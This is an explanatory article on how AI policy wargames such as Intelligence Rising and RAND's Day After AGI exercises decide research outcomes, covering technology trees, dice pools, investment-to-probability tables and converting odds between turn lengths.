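# Resolving AI capability jumps and research breakthroughs in strategy games

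## How AI strategy games decide whether research succeeds

AI strategy games are role-playing exercises about the future of artificial intelligence. Players act as governments, AI companies and sometimes an AI system. Over a few hours, they bargain, spend money and respond to events that span weeks or years in the game. The format comes from military wargames. Universities, think tanks and AI companies now use it to teach people about AI policy or to find gaps in a government's plans. In nearly all of these games, the story depends on how AI research goes, so whoever runs one needs a way to decide that.

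Suppose a player who runs an AI company announces, "We put everything into automating our own research." Someone has to say what happens, and a full answer covers four questions:

1. Does the effort succeed?
2. How large is the advance?
3. What does it use up?
4. Who else gains?

A game may use a die roll to decide whether research succeeds without settling how much better the company's AI becomes, what the work costs, or who gets the result. Cost matters because a company that moves every researcher onto automation has nobody left to build the products that pay for next year's work. A rival with a spy inside the company may also gain the advance that the company paid for. Because players react to these outcomes, a ruling about research can decide whether the game ends in war. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that teams in the game Intelligence Rising sometimes resort to military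 action when they think they are falling behind, to keep the leader from deploying its most advanced AI.

### Rules, judgment and chance

In wargame design, adjudication means deciding what a player's move achieves. The umpire is whoever adjudicates, whether a person, a panel or an AI. Depending on the game, the umpire is called a facilitator, game master or adjudicator.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* sorts adjudication mainly by how much it leaves to the umpire. In rigid adjudication, the result is set by predetermined rules, data and procedures. In semi-rigid adjudication, the umpire starts from the rules' result and may modify or overrule it. In free adjudication, the umpire decides from professional judgment and experience alone. The handbook also lists consensual adjudication, in which players and umpires settle the result by collective opinion.

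If a company tries to automate its research, the umpire in a rule-bound game might look up the company's spending in a table, find a 40% chance of success and roll dice. In a semi-rigid game, the umpire makes the same roll but can overrule a successful one, perhaps because a cyberattack wrecked the company's data center a turn earlier. In a free game, the umpire has no table and decides the result by thinking about the move.

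A game that uses dice can still rely on a referee's judgment. *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery*, from CSIAC, an information center of the US Defense Department, treats the influence of chance and the referees' share in the decision as separate dimensions of adjudication. In early sessions of Intelligence Rising, a facilitator determined outcomes from a personal "world model", sometimes with the help of a random number generator, according to *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020). Designers combine the common tools of these games because each does a different job. A technology tree, a map of technologies in which some must come before others, limits what a player may attempt. A table turns investment into odds, dice draw a result from those odds, and an umpire handles whatever the other tools miss.

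Military gamers have argued for two centuries about how much to leave to the umpire. In 1824 Georg Heinrich Rudolf Johann von Reisswitz, a junior Prussian officer, showed his king a wargame called Kriegsspiel that settled combat with dice and tables. The odds of a hand-to-hand attack, such as three to two or four to one, determined which of five special dice to roll. A squadron of 90 riders could take 60 points of damage before the umpire removed it from the map. The umpire also ruled on anything the rules left out. Prussia's wars of 1866 and 1870 made the game popular, and the army then struggled to find enough officers willing to learn the rules. Lieutenant Wilhelm Jacob Meckel complained in the 1870s that the rules kept umpires from using their expertise, could not model everything that happens in a battle, and slowed play with casualty sums that hardly affected players' decisions. He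 kept the dice and loss tables but gave the umpire more discretion elsewhere. In 1876 General Julius von Verdy du Vernois dropped the rules entirely and let the umpire judge, provided the umpire explained those judgments after the game. This "free Kriegsspiel" became popular with the officer corps, and the rule-bound style fell out of favor among professionals.

### Four games that recur

Intelligence Rising is the best documented of the AI games. Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge first tried a free-form version in July 2017, and a design workshop in September 2019 produced the first structured one. In the standard game, two teams play states and two play technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses open-ended policy actions and assigns its AI researchers to projects. Dice rolls determine whether research succeeds, while an umpire resolves the policy actions and narrates the results.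 A turn represents two years and a session lasts about four hours, according to *Intelligence Rising*, a page from CSER, the Cambridge center where much of the game was developed. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games played from September 2020 to July 2024, most with 8 to 12 players, and describes Intelligence Rising as primarily a teaching game.

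The designers of Intelligence Rising added rules partly because free play demanded so much of umpires, a similar reason to the one that led Verdy du Vernois to remove rules, which too few officers could master. CSER reports that codifying the game made sessions more consistent and reduced the expertise a facilitator needs. The approaches probably differed because of what the umpires already knew. Prussian officers had trained for battle and only had to learn the rules, while an umpire in an AI game has to judge speculative research, business strategy and relations between great powers in real time, and few people know all three.

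The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the *AI 2027* scenario, runs an exercise that starts much closer to the breakthrough. It takes four hours, works for 8 to 14 people and has been run more than 30 times, according to the project's *About Us* page. Play opens in April 2027, when a US company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen its weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) and can run a copy. The starting position therefore already settles whether AI can speed up AI research and which rival shares in the gain. The project values the exercise mainly for helping it and its participants think about how artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at intellectual work generally, might arrive.

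A facilitator from the AI Futures Project guides the play. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes a session in which AI abilities grew at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*, with each 30-minute round covering a few months. Dice determined which values the AI started with. The project reports that most runs end with superintelligence. If the other runs resemble Adler's, this result is weak evidence about how fast real research will go, because the forecast set the pace and the players supplied the politics around it.

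In the Day After AGI exercises run by RAND, an American policy research organization, players respond to research that has already happened. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format, in which 10 to 16 participants spend two hours on a prewritten crisis in two turns. In the four runs of the Robot Insurgency scenario, participants played senior members of the US National Security Council, and a facilitator playing the National Security Advisor led the discussion while notetakers recorded it. RAND's analysts then look for the judgments, capabilities and plans that participants found they needed. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in the program's first year or so, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number in the hundreds. The scenario's writers decide every research outcome before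 play begins, so no participant could make the opening move about automating research.

The Endgame, by D. Scott Phoenix, leaves the most to the game master's judgment. About 40 people played an early version in Berkeley, California, before Phoenix took it to a conference attended by AI executives. The game had three rounds and lasted about an hour and a half. Teams represented AI companies, the US and Chinese governments, investors, the public and the AI itself. Nobody tracked money, staff or chips. A team playing OpenAI could declare that it was releasing a new model, and the game master decided what followed. A team could also declare that it was putting everything into automating its own research. The rules didn't specify what it had to give up to do so, and it could make the same move again the next round.

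### Teaching games and analytical games

How good a ruling has to be depends on the game's purpose. A teaching game needs quick rulings that players find plausible. Intelligence Rising's *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a set of slides for players, allows each team two actions a round, over four to six rounds of about half an hour each. With four teams, that makes 32 to 48 rulings a session, not counting research, so the umpire can spend a few minutes at most on each. Small errors in the odds do little harm if players still learn why companies race and why agreements between states break down.

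An analytical game uses its results as evidence about the world, so a skeptic has to be able to ask why a move succeeded and whether it would succeed again. The UK Ministry of Defence describes a wargame commissioned by FMC Corporation, a maker of armored vehicles, about merging with a division of General Dynamics. The game pointed to a different partner, and the head of FMC refused to believe it. He relented only after the team had rerun the game several times with different base assumptions and got the same outcome. He could easily have dismissed a single run decided by an umpire who gave no reasons.

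The same handbook gives separate design steps for training games and analytical games. The steps for training games focus on who will be trained and how the game should affect them. The steps for analytical games add metrics, a record of assumptions and people who can vouch for the validity of the findings, and only these steps explicitly mention adjudicating outcomes. However, the handbook calls for openness in both kinds of game about how results came about.

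The *Wargaming Handbook* from CICDE, the French armed forces' doctrine center, pairs analytical games with rigid rules, algorithms and the most realistic data possible, and educational games with rigid or semi-rigid rules. AI games do not fit that scheme well. RAND's exercises, the most analytical of the four, have no rules for research, perhaps partly because the realistic data are missing. The British handbook recommends rigid methods for clear, easily defined problems such as combat, and freer ones for "soft" problems. AI research falls between the two, because a game can count the researchers and chips involved but nobody has a reliable table of what they will produce.

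RAND avoids this problem by scripting the breakthrough. Different groups then face the same crisis, apart from small changes that Smith and colleagues made between runs to sharpen the discussion, so analysts can compare the groups' responses. Because the breakthrough is scripted, however, the exercise can't show which research strategies work.

Treating a teaching game's results as findings causes problems. Gruetzemacher and colleagues built Intelligence Rising so that companies race ahead unless governments act early, and they report that in most games the companies' progress outpaced the governments' ability to plan for it. That result is partly a design choice, but players in government roles saw the problem recur several times in a game and still mostly reacted late, which could be evidence. The facilitators also varied in how they resolved some actions, such as the nationalization of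 a company, and the paper acknowledges that this makes the games harder to compare.

### Three tests

An adjudication method can work well on ordinary turns but fail on the most important moves. Three kinds of move are good tests because each makes a different part of the ruling difficult.

A capability jump is an advance within one turn that is much larger than the preceding trend predicts. A company that automates its research is hoping for one. A game in which AI climbs one level per turn cannot produce a jump, however well the company plays. An umpire who decides outcomes by judgment can grant one at any time, and might do so just to create a crisis in the story. Umpires also err toward caution. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that moderation, or steering results toward the average, can hide how vulnerable a plan is to chance and bad luck. A method for resolving research must allow jumps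 and give some reason for how often they occur.

Another test is whether a method accounts for limits on compute, meaning the chips used to train and run AI and the amount of calculation they perform. A method passes if a shortage of chips changes the ruling, and if chips that a player uses on one project are unavailable for the next. The designers of Intelligence Rising structured the game in 2019, when much of the talent had gathered at the laboratory DeepMind, and they treated talented researchers as the scarce input. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that compute has since become a dominant factor in who holds power at the frontier. In the version that Avin and colleagues describe, a research project gets one die for each unit of talent, so a company with no chips would roll as many dice as an equally staffed company with a full data center.

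Breakthrough claims are the hardest test. In these, a player asserts that their side has achieved a technical advance, whether or not the rules provide for it. For example, a player might say that their company's researchers have found a way to train the same model with a tenth of the chips, an advance that isn't on the technology tree. The umpire has to decide whether the claim is true in the world of the game, and the other players have to decide whether to believe it. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a RAND exercise with the second problem built into its scenario. China starts a $200 billion program to reach AGI within 12 months. A leading US company then asks Washington for support, having crossed a performance threshold that it claims represents AGI. Across six runs, participants found that they had to judge whether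 such technical claims were true before they could settle on a response.

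## Technology trees and research tracks

Each node in a technology tree is an advance that research can produce, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first is a prerequisite for the second. The structure is a directed acyclic graph, which means that following the arrows never leads back to the starting node. "Tree" is a loose name for it, because a technology can have several prerequisites. A research track is the simplest version, a single line of numbered levels.

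Play the Past's *Science Grows On Trees* explains the idea with the tree from the computer game Civilization II. A player whose nation has discovered the Alphabet may choose Writing as the next goal. The nation earns research points each turn and discovers Writing when it has enough. The player can then build libraries, which increase the nation's research, as Flash of Steel's *Science in Strategy Games* (2012) describes. Writing also unlocks Literacy if the nation has Code of Laws. The player then picks a new goal.

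Prerequisites set a minimum time for research. Literacy requires Writing and Code of Laws, which both require the Alphabet. A nation that could work on any number of discoveries at once and finish each in a turn would still need three turns for these four discoveries: one for the Alphabet, one for Writing and Code of Laws together, and one for Literacy. More money lets a player research more discoveries at the same time, but it can't shorten the longest chain of prerequisites.

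### From board game to AI game

Histories of the technology tree usually start with Civilization, a board game that the British designer Francis Tresham published in 1980. Tabletop Gaming's *‘In 200 years people will be playing this game’* (2019) calls the tree the game's most radical feature. Jones (1990), in a guide to the game, describes a system looser than a tree. Players buy cards of 16 kinds, such as Pottery, Astronomy and Democracy, with values from 30 to 240 points, and the cards they already hold can lower the price of others. To enter the fourth of the game's five epochs, the Early Iron Age, a player needs seven cards, but the rule doesn't specify which seven.

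Flash of Steel dates the first technology tree to Sid Meier's Civilization, the 1991 computer game, arguing that no earlier game had a branching series of technologies. Disagreement over this claim is mostly about what counts as a tree, because a discount makes one route cheaper but leaves other routes open, while a prerequisite closes them.

Shahar Avin, who conceived Intelligence Rising, had already added AI to Civilization V, a later game in Meier's series. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) describes this 2017 add-on, called Superintelligence. A player can win by creating an artificial superintelligence but risks creating an unsafe one that causes an existential catastrophe. Similarly, in Intelligence Rising, a team wins if it safely develops a transformative AI, and everyone loses if a team develops one without enough safety measures.

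### The Intelligence Rising tree

The 2019 version of Intelligence Rising had a branching technology tree that ran from left to right. Avin and colleagues gave each technology a set of products and capabilities that teams could build once they had it. A card for each product listed the technology it required and its effect on the game's scores. Every turn, teams divided their units of research talent between pursuing new technologies and developing these products and capabilities.

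The Intelligence Rising slides for players include an example from the first level of language research. A company assigns talent to a technology called General Language Model. If the research succeeds, the company gains a unit of talent and can start on two applications. Prompt Continuation, a product, adds a point to the company's budget, and Automated Propaganda, a capability, adds a point to its soft power, the score for influence. The company must then decide whether to build these or continue toward the next level.

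Under the rules in the slides, teams have to assign all their talent every turn. A company that wants to slow down can move its researchers to products or safety work, but it can't leave them idle. The game is therefore a poor test of whether a company would cut its research overall.

The branching tree gave players too much to choose from. If each technology opens two more technologies and two applications, a team that starts with one option and pursues only technologies has 16 options after five successes. Avin and colleagues found that players with many options either chose at random, settled quickly for something good enough, or aimed for one distant technology. They suspected that real decision-makers would have the same trouble if AI sped up AI research.

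The designers reduced the tree to two "lanes", effectively research tracks, for the online version, which they began testing in April 2020. One lane covers language and world-modeling (representing how the world works). The other covers reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) in increasingly complex environments. CSER explains that the designers simplified technology development to keep the game focused on its objectives and make it easier to evaluate.

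The simplified tree has four levels. At the fourth, according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, basic research leads to only two possible kinds of advanced AI. One is AGI, which in this game means an agent that pursues goals. The other is Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), an idea from the researcher Eric Drexler, in which a collection of specialized AI systems can together do what an AGI could, without any single agent in charge. Players can therefore disagree about which of the two to build.

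Safety technologies are on the tree too, but teams can reach AGI without them. The facilitator considers them at the end, when checking whether the finished system is safe. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that companies often ignored safety until they were close to the last level, then hurriedly assigned researchers to the technologies they had skipped. No team delayed deployment over safety concerns, although facilitators explicitly offered the choice in almost all games. If the designers had made safety technologies prerequisites for AGI, companies could not have skipped them, and the game could not have shown whether players would neglect safety.

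The online version also added "concerns", predefined harms that come with applications and can be reduced by players' efforts. A company may profit from a product while the product's harms lower global stability, a score that all teams share. Everyone loses if it reaches zero. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe one pattern in which stability starts at 7 out of 10 and falls to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn, mainly because of neglected concerns or hostile moves between the United States and China.

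In 2023 the designers added a policy tree, based on newer research about how to govern advanced AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues excluded the games that used it, so all 43 games they analyzed had a technology tree but no policy tree. That may help explain why governments reacted late. Government players struggled to think of effective regulations and had to invent every policy under time pressure, while companies had a list of things to research. Comparing games with and without the policy tree could show how much of the governments' delay came from not having such a list.

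### What a tree takes for granted

Designers of any tree of this kind have to assume they know where research can lead. Players who can see AGI on the chart can work backward from it and research only what they need. Real laboratories have no such chart and may spend years on a method without knowing whether it leads anywhere. A tree removes that doubt, even if chance decides whether each attempt succeeds.

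The designers also fix the order in which players can research technologies. In Intelligence Rising, players reach transformative AI through language, world-modeling and reinforcement learning because that was a reasonable guess in 2019 and 2020. If some other method had turned out to matter more, players could not have discovered it through the tree.

A company's progress also comes in whole levels, so a system that is nearly good enough to automate research has no more effect than one that is nowhere close. This makes scoring easy but hides the gradual improvement that a government might notice in time to act.

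Finally, all players share the same technology tree. A Chinese company with few chips and an American one with many may advance at different speeds, but the Chinese company can't respond to its shortage by taking a different route, such as developing methods that need less computation.

Designers accept these assumptions partly for convenience. Play the Past's *Social Construction of Technology in Games* points out that it is easy to make a tree of inevitable advances and much harder to let society influence which technologies people pursue. *Playing Games with Technology*, an article about the Civilization series, warns about players who accept such assumptions uncritically. The risk is probably greater in a teaching game, where participants expect the material to be true. Someone could conclude that AGI is four steps beyond the first language models because the board showed four steps.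 The facilitators of Intelligence Rising already told players after each game that its timeline was faster than many experts expected, and they could add that the order of the technologies is a guess.

### Hidden, blind and random trees

Commercial games have loosened the standard tree in several ways, and most would carry over to an AI game.

| Variant | How it works | Example | What it loosens |
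|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tree | Players see only what they can research now | An umpire keeps the full chart | Known destinations |
| Blind research | Players set a broad priority and the game picks the technology | An option in Alpha Centauri (1999) | Control over the next step |
| Random draw | Players choose from a few technologies drawn at random | Stellaris (2016) | The same path for everyone |
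| Partial tree | Each player gets only part of the full tree | Master of Orion (1993) | The same path for everyone |
| Discount | Earlier technologies make later ones cheaper | Civilization (1980) | The fixed order |
| Threshold | Any set number of technologies opens the next era | Civilization (1980) | The fixed order within an era |

Blind research may be the closest match to how a company's leaders steer its work, because they decide where researchers look but can't order a specific breakthrough. In Alpha Centauri the priorities are exploration, discovery, building and conquest. An AI company's priorities might be cheaper training, more capable agents and safety. The player running the company would choose one, and the umpire would pick a suitable technology from a hidden list.

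Hiding the tree can cause trouble if players don't know how much is hidden. In one online session of Intelligence Rising, Alphabet's player openly researched human-level decision-making, believing this would complete a transformative AI. One more step remained, and China attacked the company with military and cyber power before it could take that step. Alphabet's last attempt, made with a single unit of talent, failed. A real laboratory could also misjudge how much work was left, but here the player had misunderstood the rules. An umpire who hides part of the tree should say so at the start, so that players treat the number of remaining steps as uncertain.

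Random draws make it harder to compare sessions, because one group may do better just because it drew better technologies. An analyst can avoid this by shuffling the deck once and using the same order for every group. Players would still face an unfamiliar future, and differences between groups would come from their decisions and the dice.

None of these variants adds a technology that the designers didn't think of. A random draw can surprise the players, but someone wrote every card in the deck beforehand. Blind and hidden trees are good at recreating the uncertainty of researchers who don't know which known idea will work, but they can't introduce ideas that nobody has had.

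### Gaps and benefits

Gruetzemacher and colleagues consider their tree a surprisingly reasonable approximation of AI progress through 2024, but they list several developments that the game handled badly. The game gave the leading roles to large companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft, while start-ups were developing the most innovative AI. Facilitators could introduce a start-up as a sudden event, but start-ups had no lasting role in the story.

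A longer list of technologies would not fix this, since the problem is which actors get to research them. The designers kept the cast small because they had tried other kinds of teams in early free-form games, and those that neither had advanced research of their own nor governed it had few options and little effect on the outcome. That reason doesn't apply to a start-up at the front of the field, which does have advanced research. Microsoft partly filled the gap, because the designers had chosen it mainly for its $1 billion investment in OpenAI in 2019.

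Companies that no player controlled could also upset players' plans. Earlier in the session in which China attacked Alphabet, the teams had agreed to stop research on more capable AI, expecting this to halt AI progress in the game. The facilitator then explained that companies without a player, such as OpenAI, would keep advancing.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also acknowledge that the game does not account for the rise of companies that release their models openly, such as Mistral and Meta. Teams can publish their research, so the tree can represent the result of an open release. But the game has no company that gives its models away as a strategy and keeps doing so whatever the other teams agree. Adding one would require a new team or a standing rule, such as a fixed delay after which a technology becomes available to everyone.

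The designers also failed to anticipate ChatGPT specifically, although they had modeled a general boom in AI products. ChatGPT was a surprise largely because so many people adopted it so quickly, and a tree that fixes each product's effect in advance can't produce that kind of surprise. In the players' slides, Prompt Continuation, the product that follows from a general language model, is always worth one point of budget. A designer could make the effect variable, so that the same product might earn nothing or transform the company's finances.

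Despite these gaps, the designers report two main benefits, one of which is consistency. Avin and colleagues found it difficult to identify patterns across the free-form games because the scenarios varied so much, and the more structured version made patterns easier to detect. When every group goes through the same levels, an observer can ask why one group signed a treaty at level three and another went to war. But the technology develops consistently only because the designers wrote it that way, so 43 games in which language models lead to AGI are no evidence that they will.

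A technology tree also gives players a shared picture of the future. According to CSER, moving from free play to set rules let a wider range of people participate fully. Someone who has never trained a model can see what a company has, what it can try next and what might follow. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that a concrete path from the present to a very different world helped players take large changes seriously, and that the tree gave players a more nuanced understanding of AI progress. These are impressions that the facilitators, who also designed the game, formed from the games and the conversations afterward.

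For a teaching game, the benefits probably outweigh the gaps. Players can learn why companies race even if nobody plays a start-up, and a facilitator can mention what is missing. The gaps matter more in an analytical game, because the list of companies and technologies largely determines which strategies can succeed. For instance, an analyst using the tree to study agreements between leading companies could overestimate how well those agreements work if the tree left out a newcomer that never signed.

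### A discovery that skips a level

Under the normal rules of Intelligence Rising, a company can complete at most one level of a lane per turn. Teams commit their researchers before the facilitator resolves the turn, so they can't start on a newly opened level until the next turn. A company that has completed level one of the language lane can't jump to level three, even if its level-two research turns up a method that would produce a level-three system. Completing four levels takes at least four turns, or eight years, however much talent the company has.

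The facilitator can overrule the tree and grant level three. This saves the company a turn, and each government loses the two policy actions it would have taken in that turn. The facilitator must also decide what happens to level two. A company that can build a level-three system could probably also build the level-two products, but it would still need researchers to develop them. A sensible ruling is to unlock those products without awarding their benefits.

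The concerns matter more. They come with applications, so if the company goes directly to level three, nobody experiences the harms of level-two products, and governments that wait for harms before acting get less warning as well as less time. Under the ordinary rules, every government sees each level before the next one arrives, which may make the game too generous to governments even though they usually fall behind.

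The closest thing to such a jump in the published rules is a breakthrough that the facilitator introduces as an independent discovery. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention this as one way several teams can develop transformative AI on the final turn. Because the breakthrough is public, it advances the whole field and doesn't reward any company for its own research.

A designer who wants companies to choose when to jump could borrow the discount from the 1980 board game. For example, level two might take 4 units of research effort, and level three might take 6 for a company that has level two but 15 for one that doesn't. Going step by step would take 10 units over two turns, and skipping would take 15 in one. A company with enough researchers could then skip level two and gain a two-year lead. This suits a deliberate gamble, but every player would see how much effort skipping takes and could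 predict who might try it.

An unexpected discovery needs a different rule. The designer could add an arrow from level one to level three, with a much lower chance of success than the ordinary step. Each time a company researched level two, it would also have a small chance of reaching level three. The tree can show where this shortcut leads, but the designer needs some other basis for deciding whether the chance should be one in ten or one in a hundred.

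## Dice and investment-to-probability tables

A designer who adds a shortcut to a technology tree has to decide how likely it is to work, and many games make that chance depend on how much players spend. In some, players buy dice and roll them. Others use an investment-to-probability table, which gives the chance of success for each amount of money, staff or compute, and then draw the result at random. Anyone who knows the dice rules can work out the equivalent table.

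### Research talent as dice

Intelligence Rising uses a dice pool, in which a player rolls a set of dice together and counts the successes. A team rolls one die for each unit of talent it puts on a project. According to the game's player slides, the dice are six-sided and a 5 or 6 is a success, so each die has a one-in-three chance of success. The slides don't specify how many successes a technology requires, so we assume for now that one is enough.

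The research then fails only if every die fails. One die fails with probability 2/3, two dice both fail with probability 2/3 × 2/3, and *n* dice all fail with probability (2/3)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (2/3)^n.

| Dice | At least one 5 or 6 | Added by the last die (percentage points) | Two or more 5s or 6s | At least one 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33 | 0% | 17% |
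| 2 | 56% | 22 | 11% | 31% |
| 3 | 70% | 15 | 26% | 42% |
| 4 | 80% | 10 | 41% | 52% |
| 5 | 87% | 7 | 54% | 60% |
| 6 | 91% | 4 | 65% | 67% |

Each extra researcher helps less than the one before, and no number of them makes success certain.

Suppose a company has six units of talent and two technologies to research. If it puts all six on one technology, it has a 91% chance of getting that technology. If it puts three on each, it has a 70% chance of getting each one and a 50% chance of getting both. Its chance of getting at least one is still 91%, because it gets neither only if all six dice fail. Splitting is therefore the better choice unless one technology matters much more than the other, as the last step to AGI does in a close race.

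The advice reverses if a technology requires two successes. Six dice on one project then give a 65% chance of getting the technology, while splitting them evenly between two projects gives each a 26% chance. With the split, the company has a 45% chance of getting at least one technology and a 7% chance of getting both. A designer may require two successes instead of one only to slow research down, but the change also rewards players for concentrating talent rather than spreading it.

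The number of successes a technology needs affects what players learn. RAND's *Hedgemony* (2020) is a tabletop game about defense strategy in which players representing the United States, its partners and its competitors allocate limited forces and a renewable pool of resources. According to The Washington Times (2020), it uses dice and cards for random events, such as a terrorist attack. Michael Linick, who helped design it, argued that hedging is the best way to deal with an uncertain world. Players of an AI game would also learn to hedge if a technology needed one success, but they might learn to put all their resources into one project if it needed two.

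### Buying dice in Axis & Allies

In Axis & Allies, a board game about the Second World War, players pay for research with money that could have bought troops. The 2013 rulebook for the Europe 1940 edition, from Wizards of the Coast, includes an optional research rule for players who combine that edition with the Pacific one. Each die costs 5 units of the game's money, and a country makes a breakthrough if it rolls at least one 6. The chance with n dice is 1 − (5/6)^n, shown in the last column of the table above. Germany starts with an income of 30, so it could buy six dice for a 67% chance of a breakthrough, but it would have nothing left for its army.

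Extra sixes have no effect, so buying more dice at once raises the average cost of a breakthrough. A country that buys one die per turn spends 30 on average for its first breakthrough, while one that buys six at a time spends 45. The rule plausibly reflects how parallel teams in a crash program duplicate one another's work.

A successful country then picks one of two charts, and another die determines which of the chart's six technologies it gets. A player who spends all 30 hoping for heavy bombers has only an 11% chance of getting them if the country has none of that chart's technologies yet. This resembles the blind research in Alpha Centauri. The new technology takes effect at once. Other countries may develop it too, but the owner can't share it.

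When a research attempt fails, the Axis & Allies player loses the money spent on it, while the Intelligence Rising player gets the same researchers back next turn and loses only time and whatever else they could have worked on. Deciding whether to do research at all is therefore harder in Axis & Allies.

### What a failure leaves behind

Some editions of Axis & Allies gave players tokens for failed research rolls and others gave them nothing, according to *FAQ and questions*, a forum post about a homemade set of research rules. The post calls research without this compensation "a naked gamble". In another thread, *Are Tech Dice back to only one roll per 5 IPCs spent?*, players compare the rules with those of the Anniversary Edition, which lets players who miss roll the same dice again next turn. One player wanted that rule back because it encourages more research. Under that rule, a single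 die rolled over four turns has the same 52% chance of producing a 6 as four dice rolled once, at a quarter of the price.

Even with rerolls, the die has the same 17% chance of success after ten failures as on the first turn. The conditional chance per turn (the probability that something happens this turn given that it has not happened yet) never changes. Intelligence Rising works the same way if a team keeps the same talent on a project and successes don't carry over. A constant chance suits a search for an unknown idea, where a year of failure may leave researchers no closer. It is a poor model of large engineering projects, since a company two years into one should be nearer to finishing than a company that has just started. At the other extreme, research points in Civilization II accumulate and chance plays no part.

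GMT Games' *Research & Diplomacy Tables* (2018) fall between the two. They belong to A World at War, a detailed strategy game about the same war. In general research, a total of 8 or more is a breakthrough, and a total from 2 to 7 leaves a bonus of 1 to 6 for later research. If the rule is simplified so that a player rolls one die, adds 3 for the year's spending and adds any bonus from the year before, the chance of a breakthrough is 33% in the first year and, if that attempt fails, 96% in the second. Without the bonus, the second-year chance would also be 33%.

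The same tables include a rule for learning from failures in the field. An untested plutonium bomb detonates only on a 6, but each failed detonation adds 1 to the next roll. Counting only that bonus, the first bomb has a 17% chance of working, the second 33% if the first fails, and the third 50% if both fail. The chance that at least one of the three works is 72%, compared with 42% without learning. A designer could use the same rule for AI training runs, with each failed run improving the odds of the next.

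For jets and rockets, a total of 3 or less cancels the project, and a poor result in uranium separation leaves a penalty. Both rules discourage players from starting projects they can barely fund. GMT Games also limits how fast players can spend. On the most advanced projects, a player may invest one research point in the first year, two in the next and so on, so a rich country can't fund the whole program at once. Under the talent-dice rule, by contrast, a company that ignored a technology for years can put all its researchers on it in a single turn.

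### Shared difficulty and opposed rolls

When two companies roll separately for the same technology, one company's failure gives the other no information. In real research, every company may fail because the method they share doesn't work. Separate rolls make it very rare for every company to fail. If four companies each roll three dice, the chance that all four fail is less than 1%.

An umpire can fix this by secretly drawing a card for each technology at the start of the game. Suppose one card in four marks a dead end, where no roll succeeds, and for other technologies a die succeeds on a 3 or higher. A company with three dice has a 72% chance of success, about the same as before, but the chance that all four companies fail is now 25%. Players also have a reason to watch one another. After one company fails with three dice, the chance that the technology is a dead end rises from 25% to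 90%, and a sensible rival would work on something else. The failed company therefore has a realistic reason to hide its result, which it wouldn't have if the dice were independent.

Some games let rivals affect the roll. In George Mason University's *GAME RULES Kaliningrad 2018* (2018), the other teams argue for or against an action. The facilitator weighs those arguments and the action's difficulty, then adds a modifier to a roll of two dice. The effect of a modifier depends on how hard the action is. If an action needs at least 8, a bonus of 1 raises the chance of success from 42% to 58%. If it needs a 12, the same bonus raises the chance from 3% to 8%. A facilitator who awards bonuses by feel may therefore change the odds much more or much less than intended.

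In a fully opposed roll, both sides roll dice and the side with more successes wins. This suits espionage or sabotage, where one side is trying to stop the other. If a spy rolls three dice against a security team's two, with 5s and 6s succeeding, the spy wins 43% of the time, loses 21% and ties 35%. Counting ties as wins for the spy would raise the spy's chance of success to 79%.

Opposed rolls are a poor fit for two companies pursuing the same technology, because one company's discovery doesn't prevent the other's. It is better for each company to roll separately and take a penalty only when a rival interferes. A World at War does this for the German nuclear program, subtracting 2 from its roll for a controlled chain reaction if the Allies hold Oslo.

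### Pass, fail or something in between

A pass-or-fail roll determines whether research succeeds but leaves the size of the advance to another rule. In Intelligence Rising, the technology tree determines the size, because a success completes one level and brings fixed benefits. A graded table can determine both with one roll. For jets in A World at War, a total of 9 lets a country build one unit, 10 allows two, 11 allows three, and 12 or more allows four, with their full range.

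Counting successes would turn the talent dice into a graded system. Three dice produce no successes 30% of the time, one success 44%, two 22% and three 4%. One success might complete the technology, two might also bring a free product, and three might open the next level immediately. Talent would then bring larger advances as well as more frequent ones, so adding grades without changing anything else makes the richest company stronger.

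### Changing the length of a turn

Odds apply to a specific length of time. Avin and colleagues used turns of one or two years in their free-form games, while games about a rapid takeoff may use turns of a few months. A designer who reuses odds in a game with a different turn length has to convert them.

If *p* is the chance of success in a year and *t* is the length of the turn in years, the chance of success per turn is 1 − (1 − p)^t. As with dice, a team fails for the whole year only if it fails in every turn, so the chances of failure in each turn must multiply to 1 − p. A 50% chance per year becomes 29% for a six-month turn, 16% for a three-month turn and 6% for a one-month turn.

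Leaving an annual *p* of 50% unchanged for each three-month turn gives a 94% chance of success within the year, which is far too high. Dividing *p* by four gives 12.5% per turn and 41% over the year, a smaller error in the other direction.

The errors are larger when turn lengths differ more. One die in Intelligence Rising gives a 33% chance over a two-year turn. In a game with three-month turns, the equivalent chance is 5%. If the designer keeps the 33% without converting it, a single researcher has a 96% chance of succeeding within two years, and players would wrongly conclude that AI research moves extremely fast.

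Halving the turn length means halving the dice pool, so six dice every two years become three dice every year. However, this preserves only the chance of at least one success. A team limited to one level per turn now has two attempts in two years and a 50% chance of completing two levels, which was impossible in the original game. To keep the same pace, a designer also has to limit levels per year.

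The formula also assumes that the chance stays constant throughout the year. It therefore doesn't apply to a project that takes at least nine months, which can't finish in the first three, or to one whose odds improve with every failure. For such projects, the designer should set the chance for each turn directly and check that the chances combine to give the intended total.

### Where dice help and where they mislead

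Dice show players that research outcomes are uncertain. A player who commits six units of talent still has a 9% chance of failing, and one who sees that happen is less likely to believe afterward that the failure was inevitable. Dice also protect the umpire from suspicions of favoritism, which may arise if the umpire simply rules that a Chinese company's research failed and an American one's succeeded. Players can still object to the number of dice that each company received.

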